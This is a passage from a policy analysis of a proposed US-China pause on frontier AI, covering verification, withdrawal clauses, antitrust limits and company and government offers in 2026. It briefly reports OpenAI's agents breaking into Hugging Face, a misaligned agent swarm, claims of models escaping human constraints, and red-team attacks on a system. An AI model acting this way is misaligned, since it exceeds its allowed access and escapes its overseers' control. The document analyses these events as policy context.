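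Kokotajlo has a good reply to people who think a small hidden project could move faster than that. If such a project could reach superintelligence in two years, companies with vastly more chips could do so in a few months, which would make the present race even more alarming. But this reply addresses only hidden chips, and the more serious danger late in the pause is that a country could openly abandon the agreement and use all its declared chips.

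### Would the countries destroy each other's chips?

To discourage this, Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction." The United States would build its new data centers in a country such as Mongolia, where China could seize or destroy them, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country. If the agreement collapsed, both sides would lose the computing power they had added since signing it.

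In Gan's game, a country caught cheating gets a payoff of 1.0. If losing its data centers reduced that payoff to zero, the necessary window would fall from 6.89 to 4.4 months, and the pause could hold until about month 31 instead of month 19.

The penalty works only if the victim would impose it. Davidson doubts that China would, because it would lose its own data centers by destroying those of the United States. Both countries would keep some older chips in storage, but China would have far fewer. Its computing power would fall from about half that of the United States to a tenth, so the punishment would leave China further behind. To prevent quick rebuilding, the countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the economy. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. That might make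 the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of both economies.

Plan A is much less specific about ordinary disagreements. In its scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job, American regulators consider it unsafe, and the two presidents threaten each other until they agree to ban it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments would not put their economies at each other's mercy without a procedure for settling such disputes. A Plan A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would accept a better system if someone proposed one. They think even informal bargaining would improve on the present race. That may be true, but a pause that could end with both countries' data centers destroyed needs a clearer way to settle a dispute over one experiment.

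### Would limiting the number of chips stop the clock?

In Gan's model, a limit on computing power would stop the window from shrinking, because catch-up time falls only as research capacity grows. If neither country added computing power after signing, the follower would take as long to catch up by cheating in the fiftieth month as in the first. It would also need more than Gan's 12 months, since that figure assumes its computing power keeps growing while it catches up. A later limit would also stop the shrinking, but the chips already added would still speed up a breakout. A limit that began by month 18.9 would keep the window above 6.89 months.

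The countries would have to limit research as well as chips. Algorithms that need two thirds less computing power each year would help a country that cheated almost as much as the fourfold growth in hardware that Gan assumes. The countries would also have to prevent each other from replacing old chips with faster ones.

Davidson compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder. Under Plan A, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2040, an explosion that would have taken a year before this growth might take less than a day.

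Davidson would therefore begin by halting the construction of data centers and chip factories, while letting developers slowly improve AI through better software. This would slow AI development rather than pause it, and it has drawbacks for safety. Developers with fewer chips may switch from large models that reason in readable text to smaller models whose reasoning people cannot read. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. But countries can lift a chip limit later, whereas if they build first, they would have to destroy valuable data centers to change course.

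Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who co-wrote Plan A, thinks building more data centers makes sense only if more computing power brings large benefits and both verification and the threat to destroy the chips are reliable. If governments doubt the last two conditions, they have good reason to limit chips during a pause, although customers would then have to share a fixed supply.

### Why not simply pause for longer?

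A longer pause would allow more safety research. In Gan's simulation, the risk of catastrophe falls from 27 percent after a 12-month mutual pause to 2.3 percent after 36 months and 1.5 percent after 48. These figures assume that both countries comply and that the first to finish ends the danger from both. The second and third years together therefore reduce the risk much more than the fourth.

Alexander argues that an agreement should achieve its aims within a decade or two because treaties eventually collapse. START, the nuclear arms treaty of 1991, and its successor New START together lasted about three decades, but the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran broke down much sooner. As chips and algorithms improve, hidden projects also become able to train dangerous AI on modest equipment. Delaying AI also prolongs the world's exposure to dangers that AI might reduce, such as pandemics.

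People who favor a complete shutdown disagree mainly about how long a deal could last. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Nate Soares doubts that Plan A would work because researchers and their AI assistants would probably settle on wrong answers about alignment. The AI Futures Project agrees that a stable shutdown would be better, but thinks a shutdown could plausibly collapse within a decade and set off a more dangerous race. Kokotajlo would let Plan A's pause continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, so a stable agreement matters to both plans.

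### Deciding when to relax the limits

A pause could end because AI has become safe to develop or because somebody has lost patience. Finke examined eight sets of international agreements and found that none specified an achievement that would end the whole treaty. Most of their termination rules concern countries that want to leave early.

Finke therefore compares conditions for relaxing a limit on computing power, which countries could raise in steps. He rates each on whether it reflects the real danger, whether countries can verify it and how much freedom it leaves them. He also considers whether similar conditions have worked before:

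| Condition for relaxing the limit | Reflects the danger | Easy to verify | Leaves countries free | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint international AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| None, so all parties must agree to end it | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

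Everyone can verify that a date has passed, but that doesn't show whether AI is safe. Companies that expect the limit to lapse can also prepare to race as soon as it does. Finke does not discuss one advantage of a short fixed term, which is that it can end before a cheating follower overtakes the leader. In Gan's example, the follower initially needs 12 months to catch up, so it could not overtake during a six-month pause even if nobody detected its cheating. But if the countries renewed the pause without checking for hidden progress, the follower could finish catching up during the second term.

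Expert judgement addresses more directly whether a pause should end, but governments would have to decide what to ask the experts. If they asked a council to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, they might reject its answer because they accepted more risk or cared more about unemployment. Finke suggests that the council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems.

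Those problems could become safety milestones. Researchers might have to prove mathematically that an AI system obeys certain requirements, explain its outputs by identifying the concepts it uses, or show that determined testers cannot make it produce harmful content. Finke describes an experiment that shows why the last of these is difficult to judge. Testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none succeeded on all ten harmful tasks. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government that had relaxed its limits after the first result would have acted too early.

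If meeting a safety milestone would end the pause, companies would have a strong financial reason to satisfy its wording without making AI much safer. Under a rule that ended the pause after a period without incidents, somebody who wanted it to continue could cause an incident. A lack of incidents with today's models is also weak evidence that stronger models are safe.

Finke lists several conditions that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes for lifting its restrictions, including scientific consensus on alignment methods, strong controls on misuse and a cautious global project. These are sensible aims, but a country that benefited from the freeze could keep insisting that the evidence was insufficient.

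Finke recommends starting with a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions covering uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the countries could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This gives experts time to learn, but it favors whichever country wants to resume racing, because that country only has to refuse to agree. Delay under the draft treaty instead favors the country that wants to continue the pause. Negotiators would have to choose between these risks.

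Five years is also a long time by Gan's calculation. Finke's plan would limit the size of training runs but allow other progress, so the example does not apply directly. Still, countries that kept adding chips would need to review their monitoring well before the first term ended.

### Early withdrawal and countries that never joined

Many treaties let a country leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its most important interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing possible attacks by terrorists and hostile states. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many members still do not recognize the withdrawal. Such a clause makes governments more willing to sign, but it also lets them decide for themselves what counts as extraordinary.

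Finke recommends letting countries withdraw from an AI agreement if they give four months' notice. Open withdrawal is less dangerous to a rival than a secret breakout, because the rival can use those months to prepare. But a country could prepare in secret before giving notice, so inspections would have to continue through the notice period.

Finke includes the withdrawal clause largely because of countries outside the agreement. In his example, a country previously far behind obtains enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and begins building a data center. The fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, so a longer notice period might leave the signatories bound by the treaty after the outsider had caught up. Without such a country, Finke would not include the clause.

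Outsiders could have substantial computing power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* predicts that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have about 11 percent of the world's total by the end of the decade. It cites plans for 5 gigawatts of data centers in the United Arab Emirates and 3 gigawatts in India, and several large projects in Saudi Arabia. The United States would have just under 70 percent, so the outsiders together would have about a sixth as much, slightly more than China has today relative to the United States. No single outsider would have nearly that much, and some of the largest projects depend on American companies that Washington could order to withhold chips.

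The signatories could also give outsiders a reason to join. Plan A offers other countries data centers, access to advanced AI and a share of the wealth it creates. These incentives are more urgent because Plan A would also publish research methods, which a country that refused to join could read too.

If an outsider still came close to catching up, the signatories should not respond by withdrawing individually. If the United States left because of a project in the Gulf, for example, China would then have to race against the United States as well. The signatories could instead agree in advance to raise their common limit just enough to stay ahead of the outsider, while continuing to inspect and limit each other. They would need a shared estimate of the outsider's progress, since any signatory that wanted to resume development would have reason to exaggerate it.

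## What have companies and governments offered so far?

By 8 December 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government had offered to pause. But during the year, the heads of several leading AI companies went from saying they would like a slower pace to calling for one, and some took small steps on their own. An offer of a mutual pause would have to specify which work stops, who must join, what each side gives up, how each checks the other, what happens after a violation and when the pause ends. No offer so far specifies more than two of these.

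### Promises that depend on competitors

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. He said he thought so. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* reports that Hassabis has also said a slightly slower pace might be better for society, and that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said he would prefer a slower pace if somebody could enforce it on all competitors. At Davos, Amodei suggested that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the race would mainly be between him and Hassabis, and they could work something out.

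The pause Hassabis accepted would need China to join, while Amodei's slowdown would need China to be too far behind to matter. Neither man proposed a limit, a duration or a way to verify compliance.

A month later, in February 2026, Anthropic weakened a promise of its own. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. This capability trigger applied whatever competitors did, but Anthropic dropped it from the third version of the policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead". Under the new version, Anthropic promises a delay only if it considers itself the leader and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant, so it could continue with an equally dangerous model if it thought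 it was slightly behind.

Other companies had already made their safety policies depend partly on what their competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Under clauses like these, one careless developer could give all the others a reason to relax their safeguards. OpenAI's clause limits the damage by requiring the company to confirm beforehand that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the competitor.

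Companies have sometimes paused or slowed development without waiting for others to do the same. OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and in August it said it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, adds that Anthropic has gone back and forth on whether slowing down unilaterally is worthwhile.

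### Anthropic's conditions for a pause

In June, the Anthropic Institute, which studies the effects of AI for Anthropic, published an essay on AI systems that could design their own successors. The institute wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. It also wrote that Anthropic expects it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading developers verifiably did so too (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

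This goes further than saying that Anthropic would pause *only if* others did, because the company also expects to join a pause if its condition is met. But an expectation is weaker than a commitment, and the condition covers every developer "at or near the frontier", with no agreement on which developers those are.

The Institute gave the clearest account that year of what such a pause would need. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". These requirements cover most of the six points, but the Institute listed them as problems to solve and proposed no answers. It planned to discuss them with policymakers, researchers and other companies over the following months.

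It also argued, unusually, against pausing alone on the grounds that this would change which company was in front but would not create the wider public deliberation that the Institute thinks is missing. But a company could start that deliberation without pausing, and governments would need to take part as well as labs.

### Does US antitrust law let companies agree to pause?

A company can lawfully stop AI development by itself, but Felstead, an AI policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains that it is much less clear whether several companies can lawfully agree to stop together.

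Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. But they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. On paper, a coordinated pause is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

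The risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. Felstead applies the law to the versions that Alaga and Schuett described in 2023:

| Form of pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because the labs have not agreed on anything |
| Labs sign a contract to pause | High, because a court might condemn it automatically |
| Each lab has a separate contract with the same auditor | Lower, but one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work |
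| Congress requires the pause | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The common auditor, which Alaga and Schuett preferred, is therefore easier to defend under antitrust law than a contract between labs, but it still carries legal risk. The features that would make a pause credible, such as duties to notify, verification and penalties for leaving, would also help a prosecutor prove that the companies had an agreement.

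Safety might not be enough of a defense, even under the rule of reason. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a safety argument about frontier AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. But a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and class actions. State attorneys general could also sue, even if the federal government did not.

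A public conditional promise may also carry some antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had told investors that it would end a price war if its main rival cooperated. Valassis settled. Safety is very different from prices, and the FTC may never object to an offer like Anthropic's, but antitrust lawyers are familiar with promises to hold back if a rival does the same.

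The Justice Department and the FTC have opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents asked the agencies to protect collaboration on safety between AI labs. Guidance could clarify when the rule of reason applies to a pause, but it would not bind the courts or the states. Felstead thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution, but in June he saw no sign that one was coming. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies because they could use it to cover ordinary collusion.

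Governments could still agree on a pause and order their own companies to obey it. Antitrust law is an obstacle to a pause that companies arrange among themselves, so they depend on Congress more than their promises to one another suggest.

### The employees' letter and the word "pacing"

In July, employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for common, verifiable rules for companies and for international action. The letter gave the debate its main term, "pacing," which is a weaker demand than a pause. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz writes that most signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents want it to, and want to avoid only a far faster acceleration. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take it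 from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour.

A government could support pacing and still expect faster progress than in any earlier year. This makes pacing easier to accept at home but harder to use in an agreement with China. Inspectors can establish that a training run has stopped, but two countries could argue for months about whether progress was "too fast". The AI Futures Project suggests starting with domestic rules and extending them abroad later, although its Plan A puts the international agreement first. To write domestic rules, a government would at least have to define what it wanted China to copy.

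### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, three days after news of Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents might do. Amodei proposed three steps, which countries and companies need not take strictly in order:

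1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organization METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and assess how it trains models as well as the finished product. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledges that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
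3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators similar access. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI sells data center capacity to Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right". Musk and Hassabis also committed to admitting evaluators, according to *AI* (2026), an article critical of the plan in the conservative outlet The Patriot Post. By November, Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators.

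These commitments are the most useful thing the companies offered in 2026, because evaluators already working inside a lab could later confirm that it had stopped. Letting in evaluators doesn't slow development, but the second step would, and nobody gave a figure for it. Meta had not joined either. A month earlier, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had argued that slowing American releases "even by a month" could endanger American leadership.

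China is the hardest part of the plan. Amodei warned that if American companies slowed down more than Chinese ones, projects with Chinese government support might catch up or take the lead. He wanted any international agreement to be either highly verifiable or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic. A pause on all frontier development is not narrow, so by this standard it would have to be highly verifiable, but most of the tools for checking what chips are doing are not ready. A narrow agreement, such as one on AI that helps make biological weapons, could come sooner.

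Amodei also promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". That reassures Washington, but it signals to Beijing that the plan would keep China in second place. Anthropic's earlier paper on 2028 went further, starting from the premise that democracies must lead in AI. If that premise is not negotiable, a balanced deal would have to compensate China with something other than equality in AI.

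### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In his second essay, in November, Amodei turned to legislation, asking for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. This built on his June proposal. *Policy on the AI Exponential* had suggested treating frontier models like aircraft, with compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and a government power to block unsafe models. He added that AI might soon be more like nuclear material than aircraft, and that governments might then need stricter measures. The power to block unsafe models is a capability trigger, and nothing in his June description makes it depend on China.

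On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones. It also delayed some model training by at least six weeks.

Unlike any earlier promise, both steps specify what will be delayed and for how long. But they are very small. Lifland estimates that a six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days. The 14-day wait targets the more important process, AI's contribution to its own development, but researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. The wait may be most useful as a rule that the embedded evaluators can check and that a law could later lengthen and apply to everyone.

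### The offer of 6 December

A week later, Amodei wrote that neither Anthropic nor the US industry should pause unilaterally, but that "we should do it" if there were "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He thought such a pause very unlikely, especially one that lasted long, as The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) reports.

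Amodei considers it more realistic that measures by democracies will hold China back while China limits its own development for political reasons. According to *美만 AI 개발 멈춰선 안 돼"⋯앤트로픽, 中 포함 국제공조 강조*, an article by 정 (2026) on the Korean site iNews24, these measures would include chip controls, action against distillation and better security at laboratories. Amodei also wanted international talks on military uses of AI, such as biological weapons, the article reports.

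Reuters reports that Amodei expects a global pause to give researchers at least an extra year or two for safety work. The Korean article gives the same figure for the package of controls, and in September he had used "an extra year or two" to describe the time gained by slowing down in general. If the realistic alternative would gain about as much time as a pause, Amodei has little reason to take large risks to get one. But a year or two is a modest request. In Gan's main example, a monitored pause could hold for almost 19 months before either country stopped paying for it.

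The December post names China as a necessary party and requires verification, but it leaves open which work would stop, what China would receive, how each side would respond to cheating and when the pause would end. Amodei runs only one company, so he cannot offer an American pause. He could make a firm commitment for Anthropic by publishing what evidence would persuade it to stop and how long it would stop for.

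Under the alternative, China would slow down without a mutual agreement, partly because Washington held it back and partly for its own reasons. It could then speed up again whenever it liked without breaking a promise.

### The companies' critics

David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that the companies are already free to slow down. This is true of any single company, and OpenAI did so in July and August. Anthropic's 14-day wait also supports his point to a small degree. But a company that stops alone may lose customers to a less careful competitor, and companies that try to avoid this by stopping together may face an antitrust suit. Sacks's allies in government could test the companies' sincerity by offering them a legal way to agree on a slowdown.

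A second charge is self-interest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company, Anthropic, was beating OpenAI. Anthropic had also just reported two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

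A common speed limit would tend to preserve the existing order, and Amodei promised that American developers would keep their commercial advantage under pacing. But this motive doesn't show that the danger is unreal. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and mainly objects to letting the industry police itself. In his November essay, Amodei partly answers that objection by supporting binding law, letting states go further than Congress in most areas, and opposing any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Anthropic also announced its waiting period 11 days after its shares began trading. By then it no longer needed publicity for the sale, but it had shareholders who might object to a larger sacrifice.

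Supporters of a pause make the harsher complaint that the condition about China excuses racing. They argue that if Amodei thinks China will almost certainly refuse, he can support a pause in public while Anthropic keeps building stronger models. Some add that each developer has a duty not to advance dangerous capabilities, even if nobody else stops.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the condition. Amodei says Anthropic leads a "race to the top", in which its safety practices attract good staff and push competitors to adopt them. He admits that leading also speeds up the whole field, and that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic could therefore improve its competitors' practices without leading, and that by leading it encourages them to race towards superintelligence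 too. Amodei answers that a leader has more influence, and that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how much each effect matters. The complaint about China is easier to test, because Anthropic's own conduct affects how likely the condition is to be met. Paying for verification research or opening a lab to observers whom China would accept would make it more likely, while insisting on a permanent American lead makes it less likely. Anthropic's record is mixed. It has admitted evaluators and praised a new channel to Beijing, but it has also campaigned for tighter controls, and Amodei now supports three bills to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

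Amodei's November essay also contains the best argument against waiting for China. In Mowshowitz's summary, the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei uses this argument to defend a slowdown, but it would also support a pause shorter than the US lead.

### What Washington has offered

President Trump has not offered a pause. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that, the day after Amodei's first essay, Trump said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He also said "We could put guardrails," but complained that "very negative forces" were raising dangers that would not happen. In November, Bloomberg reported that he told foreign leaders AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that his government opposed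 "robust regulation". After Amodei's December post, The News International described Trump as still rejecting a pause because it would give China an edge.

His administration has done more to promote inspection than to slow development. It produced a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Amodei, recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. His description of the accord mentions no limits on training. If every leading American lab had embedded evaluators, the US government could much more easily prove to China that American training had stopped.

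Trump and Xi Jinping met in the United States in late September and had reportedly planned to discuss how to govern AI. After the meeting, a White House fact sheet announced steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. This is the most concrete result of their 2026 diplomacy on AI, but the fact sheet is the US government's account, not a text that both governments signed.

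A hotline would be useful in an emergency. If AI agents from an American lab broke into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, American officials could use it to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. The hotline could also let the two governments practice exchanging sensitive information about AI. But each side would decide what to report, and both could keep training models while they talked.

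### What Beijing has offered

Chinese officials have consistently supported global rules for AI without accepting or rejecting a pause. On 14 September the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered Amodei's essay by criticizing "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times treated the essay as a veiled attempt to hold China back.

A day later, Guo was more constructive, saying that China took AI's risks seriously and wanted safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control". But he also said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and called the United Nations the main channel for global governance. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), Chinese authorities had just published version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates a classification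 of risks and recommends countermeasures. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, also called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that the most advanced models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is good evidence that people close to the leadership take loss of control seriously, which would give the two countries a common interest, but it does not offer to stop any AI development.

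Chinese scholars are also following the companies' proposals. The Fudan University centre's summary of Anthropic's June essay covers both the company's support for a coordinated pause and its warning about stopping alone, and it matches the passages that Felstead quotes. Chinese readers therefore know that Anthropic's support is conditional. Other scholars, such as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, are more suspicious of the company's motives.

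China's most direct response came on 8 December, when a Bloomberg reporter asked whether Beijing agreed with a coordinated effort of the kind Amodei had described. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, did not answer yes or no. She said China had noted the remarks, then called for "genuine multilateralism" and for discussion of AI safety at the United Nations and in other multilateral forums, according to Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026).

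Much of her answer repeated Guo's from September, including the need to judge the right level of regulation and to stop AI from getting out of control. Amodei's offer had therefore not visibly changed Beijing's official position in two days. This is unsurprising, since the offer came from a company's chief executive on social media and the US president opposed it. Beijing had no reason to reveal its terms to Amodei because he could not accept them.

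Amodei's language may also have made a better answer from China less likely. A freelance policy adviser argued in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), that China was unlikely to negotiate after Amodei had called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The adviser cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, but conceded that it measured public opinion and not leaders' decisions. Governments have often negotiated with enemies they denounced, as the United States and the Soviet Union did throughout the Cold War, so the offer's missing terms are probably a larger obstacle than its tone.

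Governments disagree about where to negotiate a pause. It needs the United States and China above all, and they could settle its terms faster between themselves. China prefers the United Nations, where it can seek support from developing countries for rules that don't preserve an American lead. Xi has also presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI, which would make it awkward for China to accept an agreement built around secrecy and a ban on distillation. As a compromise, the two governments could negotiate a short halt first and then take it to the United Nations.

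### The offers against the six tests

In the table, "in principle" means that whoever made the offer accepts a requirement but has not specified how to meet it. The table includes the hotline and China's position because they are the closest either government has come to making an offer.

| Offer (2026) | Defined object | Necessary parties | Balanced obligations | Verification | Response to cheating | Term and exit |
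|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis and Amodei at Davos, January | No | In principle | No | In principle | No | No |
| Anthropic Institute's essay, June | No | In principle | In principle | In principle | No | In principle |
| Employees' letter, July | No | In principle | In principle | In principle | No | No |
| Amodei's three steps, September | No | In principle | No | Partly, at labs that admit evaluators | No | No |
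| US-China hotline, September | No, it limits nothing | Yes | In principle | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's delays, November | Yes | No, one company | No | Partly, through its evaluators | No | Yes |
| Amodei's post, 6 December | No | In principle | No | In principle | No | No |
| China's reply, 8 December | No | In principle, through the UN | In principle | No | No | No |
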